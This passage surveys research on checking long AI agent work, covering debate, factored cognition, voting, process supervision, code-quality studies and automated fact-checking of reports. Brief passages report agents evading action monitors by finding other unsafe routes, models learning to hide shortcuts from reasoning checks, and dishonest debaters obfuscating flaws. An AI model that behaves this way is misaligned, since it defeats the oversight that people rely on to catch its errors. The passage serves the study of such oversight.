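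Checking only a random sample of the steps would take even less work, but a sample is much more likely to reveal frequent errors than a single serious one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and gets 5% of them wrong. Checking 60 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one step is wrong, checking 60 gives a 6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 950.

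### Proofs that need only a few glances

A formal proof can be rewritten as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, in which any error shows up almost everywhere, so a few random checks are enough to catch it.

The method stores information as curves. Suppose part of a proof is a list of 11 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all 11, and the proof's writer makes a table of its values at 1,009 points, using arithmetic that wraps around at 1,009. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points, so changing one number in the list changes at least 999 of the 1,009 values. A checker who reads one value at random then has a 99% chance of picking a changed one. The full construction also turns the rules of logic into equations between such tables, so the checker doesn't need a correct copy for comparison.

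With this method, a checker can reach 99% accuracy by reading a fixed number of characters, however long the original proof was. But the rewritten proof is longer than the original, and a machine has to produce it. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg survey attempts to make related methods practical for people who rent computers and want to know that the results are right. They begin with the idea, from 1991, that one reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers.

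The method needs a fully formal claim because it can only turn exact rules into equations. It could check "the program returns 180 when given 200" but not "customers find the checkout easy to use". If a formal specification exists, an ordinary proof checker already saves people from reading the proof, so turning the rules into equations would mainly save machine time.

### Thinking in 15-minute pieces

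*Factored cognition* applies the same hope to questions in ordinary language. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but can delegate up to 100 smaller questions to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, two levels of copies provide over 2,500 hours of thinking, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this kind of delegation central to *iterated amplification*, his proposal for training AI. A model learns to imitate people on small pieces of work, and many copies of it then work together on larger questions.

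Ought (2020) tested whether people could check an argument by judging each step separately. An expert read a film review and wrote a true or false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review then each rated single steps, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. Most arguments had only a few steps.

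With the best settings, which the researchers picked after seeing the data, the method accepted only 1 of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. With another setting, it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of those nine false passes, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim tested whether the excitement was about the politics. The shop's invoice page has the same kind of flaw, because every line is fine but the ownership check is missing.

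### Debate

Judges might notice such gaps if someone had a reason to point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about a large code change might go:

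1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up a version number, and can ignore the rest of the code.

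A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument instead of covering them all. For a calculation with a million steps, one debater states the result at the halfway point and the other picks the half that contains a mistake. They then do the same with that half. After 20 rounds, the judge has a single step left to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate, its value and its two inputs:

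bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

This comes to about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion, so doubling the size of the calculation adds one bit. Human time per task would stay nearly flat, although the debaters' computing would still grow with the size of the task.

The formula assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any mistake that exists. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues offers some support for debate with real systems. A program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. But an agent that can see the whole digit can easily find an informative pixel, whereas both debaters may fail to find the mistake in a long argument.

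### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. They call these *obfuscated arguments*.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right.

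If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a debater who can only guess is no more likely to find the error than someone who checks a step at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few.

One response is to make the debaters write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side with limited computing power can win even against a much more powerful opponent. For a code change, however, the author would have to document how and why every piece works in terms a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written out in full can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

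*Prover-estimator debate* is a 2025 proposal for keeping debates short. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains little from hiding the flaw, even if the estimator never finds it.

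However, the method can reject correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ · ε of being wrong. In their example, the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A few bad studies don't change the majority, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q.

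Software often resembles the second case, since one broken part can break the whole program. Overlapping tests can make the argument for a program more stable, because the argument then doesn't depend on any single test. But someone has to produce those tests. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, which suits training better than approving a single release. A July 2026 revision of the 2025 paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

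### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most impressive demonstration of splitting, and it uses voting rather than debate. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time almost always failed with more than about six disks.

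The MAKER system makes a new call to a language model for every move. The model receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are unusually long or wrongly formatted, since these are often signs of faulty reasoning.

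If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, then:

chance that the right answer wins = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a single vote per move would have practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and MAKER made every move correctly.

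The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s · log s. At the same error rate, a 95% chance of success requires a lead of two for 1,000 steps and three for a million. The computing cost per step therefore rises by half when the task becomes a thousand times as long. This is close to a flat share, even with the stricter checking that longer tasks need.

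The savings depend on small steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and by the same formulas the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

Voting also depends on mistakes being mostly random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found evidence of this on the same puzzle. When models were given an explicit method for solving it, their failures fit a gradual build-up of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning. Even so, some of MAKER's steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong answer had been the model's most likely output at any step, more votes would have made that answer more certain to win.

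Few long tasks are this easy to divide. The rules of the puzzle define what a step is, and a short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Any two correct answers to a step are identical, so a program can count votes by comparing text. In a software project, by contrast, two good solutions can look completely different, and a mistake in an early choice about how to store orders may not show up until someone adds refunds weeks later.

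Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER the strategy, so it only had to carry it out. In early experiments, they let agents decide how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, and the results were promising. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable division, or none that anyone could find with reasonable resources.

### Checking how the work proceeds

*Process supervision* means checking the steps that lead to a result, whereas *outcome supervision* means checking only the result. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents them as two ends of a spectrum. If a model calculates the shop's price correctly because two of its mistakes cancel out, outcome supervision rewards it and process supervision doesn't. Feedback on steps also shows where a model went wrong, which a failed test at the end of a 40-hour task may not.

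MAKER shows how well step-by-step checks can work when every step has one right answer. Results from 2026 are less encouraging for agents that choose their own steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. In one study of household agents, monitors that watched individual actions reduced unsafe ones by 65%. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions for customers. Yet in most settings those agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

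That second result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating. The result still illustrates a general problem. A monitor that approves or blocks single actions doesn't check whether the whole sequence achieves what the customer asked for.

Process supervision during training has a further risk if the steps are the model's written reasoning, because the model can learn to hide its shortcuts, as in Google's accidental experiment. Supervising actions with visible effects, such as edits to a file, avoids part of this problem, because an edit shows up in the file even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

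### Parts that work alone and fail together

Software engineers have long divided programs into parts with agreed interfaces. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a *contract* that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A checker can then test or prove each part against its contract. If every assumption matches a guarantee elsewhere, nobody has to examine the internals of all the parts together.

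Suppose one agent writes the shop's pricing function and another writes the payment function. The pricing function returns the price in cents, so its tests check that a €200 order with the discount gives 18,000. The payment function takes euros, so its tests check that an input of 180 charges the card €180. Both functions pass their tests, but together they charge the customer €18,000 instead of €180.

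Contracts make this mistake easy to catch. One function's contract guarantees "returns cents" and the other's assumes "receives euros", so a person or a program can compare the two without reading either function.

Mistakes about timing are harder to anticipate. Suppose the order page resends a payment request if it gets no answer within five seconds, which is sensible when a connection fails. The payment function charges the card once for each request, as it should. If the bank takes eight seconds to answer, the page sends a second request and the shop charges the customer twice. Tests of the order page miss this because they use a fake payment service that answers at once or never, and tests of the payment function miss it because they send each request only once.

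The order page assumes that sending the same request twice is harmless. If its contract states this assumption, it is obvious that the payment side doesn't guarantee it. If nobody thought of the assumption, and so the contract omits it, both parts can satisfy their contracts while the program still fails. Most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems arose this way.

AI could draft the contracts, but the drafts would need checking too. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

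The amount of work needed to check the boundaries between parts depends on how the program is organised. If each part exchanges data with three others, 10 parts have 15 connections and 40 parts have 60, so connections grow in proportion to the number of parts. If every part can affect every other, 10 parts have 45 connections and 40 parts have 780. Good engineers try to limit how many others each part exchanges data with, but a shared database or memory limit can connect parts that never call each other.

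### Was a task that splits ever long?

METR's definition of a long task suggests a more basic objection. It excludes work that people can trivially split into independent pieces, such as searching for needles in a haystack of ten million words. If splitting makes a task easy to check, the task may really have been a collection of short ones, and we can't use it to judge how hard long tasks are to check.

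But this definition is about doing the work, and checking the work can be much easier to divide. Finding a proof may require someone to keep the whole problem in mind for months, but once the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check each step separately. A difficult bug may also be much easier to check than to fix, if the fix is three lines and a test that used to fail now passes.

Many large projects may also divide well enough in practice, even if dividing them isn't trivial. An engineer rebuilding a toolkit like gotree can pick one failing test, look up what the original program does, fix the difference and move on. Someone else could take over the next day without knowing much about the earlier work. Such a project can take months and still consist mostly of short pieces. The Bun port partly supports this view, since many copies of Claude worked on it at once. However, the decisive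 check was a test suite run on the finished program, so the port is better evidence that the work can be split than that the checking can.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could take projects of 10, 40 and 160 hours, have people or AI write contracts for the parts, and check every part separately. They could then test each finished project as a whole, count the errors that only this test reveals, and record the time spent on the contracts. If a 40-hour project has one such error and a 160-hour project has four, splitting keeps the errors in proportion to the work. If the errors come from pairs of parts that affect each other, the larger project could have about 16.

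The closest existing evidence comes from *SpecBench*, which found a gap between results on tests of single features and results on tests that combine them. The gap widened as programs grew, which is a bad sign for splitting long tasks into steps. But nobody had written contracts between the features, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap such contracts would have closed.

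## Which qualities of software escape automated checks?

Tests of a finished program, like contracts between its parts, cover what the program does. The people who have to maintain it also care how the code is written, and whether the program does what the client meant and not just what the request says. Five qualities often escape automated checks:

- Fit with what the client meant. The shop asks for a button that cancels an order, and the agent writes one that deletes it. The order no longer ships, so the test passes, but the shop's accountant needed the record.
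- Readable structure. In one program from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds of changes. Seven options each got an identical pair of branches.
- Consistency with the project's conventions. A project may require shell scripts that run in any standard shell. A script that works only in Bash, one particular shell, passes on the developer's machine.
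- Ease of later change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task that asks for one function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error output. This works until someone changes where the function sends warnings.
- No needless code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows an agent's function for cutting a piece out of a text. It starts with three checks on the types of its inputs, which the human version does without.

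Some of these standards escape automated checks only because no one has written them down. Once the project has a rule about shell scripts or against printing warnings directly, a program can enforce it on every later task. The work of writing such a rule doesn't grow with the number or length of tasks.

Some standards need judgement each time. A program can reject functions over 100 lines, but an agent can satisfy that limit by cutting a long function in arbitrary places, which makes it no easier to read. A general rule also can't determine whether a particular shop wants to keep cancelled orders.

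### What maintainers reject

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often these qualities matter in practice. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. The AI patches came from five models, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

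Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so objections to final details don't explain it.

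Some patches were rejected because they didn't fix the reported problem or because they broke code elsewhere in the project, which better tests could have caught. Most of the others were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially worse at it than Anthropic's models.

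METR also estimated time horizons from the same reviews. Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. The benchmark's tasks are too similar in length for either number to be precise, but the large gap between them is METR's most robust finding about horizons.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers, since each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study includes no models from 2026 and gives only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

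The comparison may be slightly unfair in both directions. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favours the AI patches. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. A small check supported this assumption, but it would be risky for SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found many tests too strict.

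### Are longer changes worse?

The human solutions in METR's 2025 study averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function.

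These results are weak evidence that acceptance falls from about half to zero as changes get longer, because only four of the long patches had passed their tests. Before the adjustment for human patches, maintainers in the 2026 study accepted between a third and a half of the patches that passed. At those rates, maintainers would reject all four by chance 6% to 20% of the time. The studies also used different projects, models and reviewers, and the earlier one has no human patches for comparison. The stricter attitude to missing tests doesn't explain the drop, though, because every patch in the 2025 study had at least three of the five kinds of problem that METR looked for.

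METR estimated that the four patches would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original tasks took. No one has measured whether that ratio holds for longer tasks. If it does, the time needed to bring code up to a project's standard would remain a constant share of task time.

### Code that agents keep extending

A single review can miss the effect of many small compromises. Orlanski and colleagues therefore had agents write 36 programs and extend them as new requirements arrived, across 196 rounds in total. The requirements describe only what a program should do, so the agent chooses the structure and must build on it in later rounds. It starts each round in a fresh session, with its earlier code but no memory of writing it.

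One of their two quality measures is *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions:

mass of a function = number of paths × √(number of lines)

erosion = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions

Paths are the different routes through a function, and each if-statement or loop adds to them. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each also have a combined mass of 200, so a program of all eleven has an erosion of 50%. The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

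Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' projects and verbosity in 75.5%. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects, while average verbosity was 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects. That ratio is rough because a step was a round of new requirements for the agents and the interval between two sampled versions for the human projects.

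Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models. A round counts as solved only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier rounds.

| Model and effort setting | Rounds solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
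| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human project's, but all of these models' code still has higher erosion. The leaderboard averages over whole projects, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' code still gets worse from round to round. Opus 5.5 wrote much cleaner code at the higher setting, for four times the price, but solved slightly fewer rounds, so cleaner code by these measures evidently didn't make the later rounds much easier.

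Two studies tested more directly whether AI-written code is harder to build on. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three changes to real Python projects. The agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. They completed the new task and kept all earlier tests passing in 33.6% of attempts when they started from the developers' code, and in 19.6% when they started from their own.

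Nearly all of this gap came from errors that hidden tests could detect. In two thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier change, and agents almost never repaired these failures. Where the code passed all earlier tests, agents did as well on it as on the developers' code (56.6% against 54.3%). This suggests that good tests would prevent most of the decay that hinders the next agent. But the sequences were short and the changes small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions.

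Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that ag-written code was usually harder for agents to build on, even when it passed its tests. They removed functions from existing projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the projects' tests. Agents then attempted a further task on both the rewritten and the original code. Their success rates were usually lower on the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, though in a few comparisons they were equal or higher. The models were older than those in Pan's study, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

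Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which tasks would go wrong. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handles bad input, for example by returning an empty value where the original reported an error, but an AI judge could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change. Pan and colleagues also found that none of their measures of code quality predicted when an agent's earlier work would hinder its later work. An automatic limit on complexity may therefore do little to help the next agent. It could still help a person who has to read the code, though neither study tested this.

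### Writing the standards down

The simplest way to pass on unwritten standards is to write them into the agent's instructions, often in a file that stays with the project. Orlanski and colleagues tried this with a list of bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models tested, the instructions improved the code from the start but mostly didn't slow its decay.

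A *rubric* goes further by listing what a reviewer should look for in one particular task. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote rubrics for 150 tasks in FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Ordinary tests cover some items, and an AI grader judges others, such as readability. A patch scores zero if it fails any *blocker*, an item whose failure would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to runs in which the model looked up a solution online. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, even though the prompts included each project's style guidelines.

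The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total. That effort is justified for a benchmark because the rubrics are reused for every model. A company that needs a task done once would usually save time by having someone read the patch instead.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives more recent results. Its requests are short, like messages between colleagues, and Snorkel AI can test for conventions that a request doesn't mention. Opus 5.5 produced working solutions in 61.8% of its attempts, but only 39.3% also passed the quality checks. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions failed the quality checks, even though Snorkel AI set low pass marks for its AI judges. The judges compare each patch with an expert's solution to the same task, and a team delegating new work doesn't have such a solution.

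A model has matched experienced engineers on at least one task. The task in Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) was to rewrite a crash-prone collaborative document editor. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 and two senior engineers scored 89 and 96, though this is a single task.

### Do AI graders agree with maintainers?

An AI grader can't agree with maintainers much more than they agree with one another. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had people judge 115 patches. They were unanimous on 81 (70%) before discussing the rest. An AI judge using a human-approved rubric disagreed with their final verdicts on 25 patches, which would mean 78% agreement if it judged all 115. Matching one final verdict is easier than getting a whole group to agree, so the higher figure doesn't make the judge more consistent than the people. In ten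 of the 25 cases the judge overlooked a requirement in the rubric, and in nine the disagreement was about changes that went beyond the task. METR's 68% reflects similar disagreement between maintainers today and the earlier decisions to merge the same human patches.

Training a grader on maintainers' past decisions would remove the need to write rubrics, but those decisions depend on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's ties to the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In another study, maintainers merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people. A grader trained on such decisions could learn to favour code that looks as if a trusted colleague wrote it.

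Ease of later change may be the easiest of the five qualities to check automatically, because a checker can attempt a change instead of giving an opinion. A team could have a second agent add a likely next feature to the finished code, run the tests, and discard the result. Snorkel AI has a similar benchmark that measures whether other agents can use the software libraries an agent designs. The check mostly takes machine time, but someone has to guess what the next feature will be. For the shop, it might be a second currency or something nobody has thought of yet.

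## Can long reports and research be checked automatically?

People also ask AI agents for market reports, financial workbooks, legal memos and research papers. These rarely come with a test suite, and a wrong figure in a report doesn't trigger an error when someone opens it. But reports consist largely of claims, many of which a checker can examine one at a time.

### Following one claim

Suppose the shop has replaced its product photos and asks an agent whether this reduced returns. The agent's report includes the sentence "After the new photos went online in March, monthly returns fell by 20%, from 500 to 400", with a link to a sales spreadsheet. An automatic checker could handle it like this:

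1. It extracts the separate claims. The photos went online in March, returns were 500 a month before that and 400 afterwards, and the difference is 20%.
2. It looks for evidence. The link works, and the spreadsheet has a column for returns.
3. It judges each claim. The column shows 500 and 400, and 100/500 is 20%. The spreadsheet doesn't mention photos, so the checker marks the date as unsupported until it finds the change in the website's records.

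If the agent wrote a program to analyse the sales data, the checker can also rerun it and compare the results with the report.

Extraction can drop a qualification such as "in March", the search can turn up an outdated file, and the judge can misread a table. If each of these three stages works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all three work for only 86% of claims.

Google DeepMind's SAFE, an early automated checker from 2024, used web searches to check individual facts in long AI answers. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts and cost less than a twentieth as much as they did.

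### Do the sources support the text?

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked AI answers to medical questions against their cited sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements had no support in their sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. The best models of late 2026 probably cite more accurately than these did.

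Wu and colleagues used a language model as the checker, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. At that accuracy, most of the claims a checker flags can still be false alarms when errors are rare. If a report has 200 cited claims, 10 of them wrong, and the checker correctly judges 88% of both the good and the bad claims, it finds about 9 of the 10 errors but also flags about 23 correct claims. At five minutes per claim, a person needs a little over two and a half hours to review the 32 flags, compared with almost 17 hours to check every claim by hand.

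A tool that checks claims one by one raises twice as many flags and misses twice as many errors in a report with twice as many claims. At best, the work of verification therefore grows in proportion to the report's length, provided that missed errors do no more harm in longer reports. Machine time could grow more slowly, because the tool can open a long source once and use it to check every claim that cites it.

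Finding contradictions requires comparing pairs of claims. For example, a report might give the shop's monthly orders as 3,200 on page 4 and 3,600 on page 30. As with program parts that can all affect one another, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims. A program can avoid most of the comparisons by grouping claims about the same quantity and comparing only within each group, but it will miss contradictions between claims that it put in different groups.

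### Ten attempts at the same report

An agent can also do the whole task several times so a checker can compare the results. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used ten attempts per task to verify reports, workbooks and software patches. The verifier is the same model that did the work. It can open the source files and run calculations, but it has no answer key or grading criteria.

They illustrate the method with a task that asks for a company's 2025 revenue, as given in its final financial report:

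1. Two attempts give $100 million, which comes from a draft. A third gives $120 million, from the final version.
2. A *disagreement resolver* investigates claims on which the attempts differ. It looks at the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million.
3. A *consensus challenger* separately investigates what all the attempts agree on. They all give the amount in dollars, but the source's metadata shows that it is in euros.
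4. A fresh session of the model reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt as a starting point, and corrects it to €120 million.

A majority vote would have chosen $100 million, with both the amount and the currency wrong.

Agreement between attempts was weak evidence that a claim was correct. Zhang and colleagues examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, counting a shared omission as agreement, and 34% of these were wrong. If errors were independent, ten attempts would almost never agree on a wrong answer. At least one attempt was correct on 74% of the 775 disputed claims, but the most common answer was correct on only 47%.

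The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, each on its own scale out of 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with access to the files, picks an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, picks an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, picks and revises | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Highest-scoring of the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

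VeriHarness scored more than six points higher than a single attempt with either model. AI judges graded much of this work, and on one benchmark Opus 4.8 wrote, verified and judged the answers, so part of the gain could come from shared preferences. But scores still rose by 4 to 5 points on a spreadsheet benchmark whose grader recalculates each workbook and compares its cells with a reference.

VeriHarness raised Opus 4.8's success rate on APEX-Agents from 35.8% to 47.5%, so more than half of the answers still failed after verification. A bank that received one of these memos would still need someone to check it.

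Picking an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and applying the revisions cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of producing the ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts at a report cost around $40. This cost would grow with the length of the task, so ten attempts at a task that takes an agent days would cost far more.

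The main limitation is errors that all ten attempts share. On the APEX-Agents tasks where the attempts disagreed, using VeriHarness to pick one raised Opus 4.8's score by 6.1 points over the average attempt. Where they all agreed, the gain was only 0.6 points. The challenger never rejected a correct shared claim, but it failed to reject many wrong ones. In about 70% of those cases, it confirmed a correct earlier result but missed an error in a later step. For example, it might confirm the revenue for two years but miss that the growth rate covers the wrong period.

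Telling the verifier which mistakes to look for helps. VeriHarness comes with a library of short guides to common mistakes in each type of document, and removing them lowered Opus 4.8's average score from 56.1 to 53.8. Zhang and colleagues also let the model extend the library after seeing graded failures on practice tasks. This added 6.8 points on new APEX-Agents tasks and 3.7 on new spreadsheet tasks. In both cases, the new guides included a warning that recalculating a figure and getting the same answer as all ten attempts doesn't confirm it. Somebody has to grade the practice tasks, but the verifier can then use the guides on any number of later tasks.

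Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model as author and verifier so that the gains couldn't come from a more capable judge. They note that a stronger verifier may do better. A company that already uses the strongest available model doesn't have that option, and its verifier may misunderstand a legal clause in the same way as the author, even after rereading the clause many times.

### Finding errors in scientific papers

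Research papers are a harder test, because their authors and reviewers have usually looked for errors already. SPOT, a benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 83 papers with 91 known errors that led to corrections or retractions. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, with a precision of 6.1%. An editor would have had to check about 16 findings for each known error the model found. Some of the other 15 could have been unrecorded errors, but the benchmark's case studies suggest this was very unlikely.

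Recall has improved since. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, without Google's tool, on the 26 *SPOT* papers in mathematics and computer science that contain faulty equations or proofs. The model found more than half of the 29 errors. This result isn't directly comparable with o3's 21.1% on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other problems, such as duplicated figures. With so few errors, the estimate is also uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

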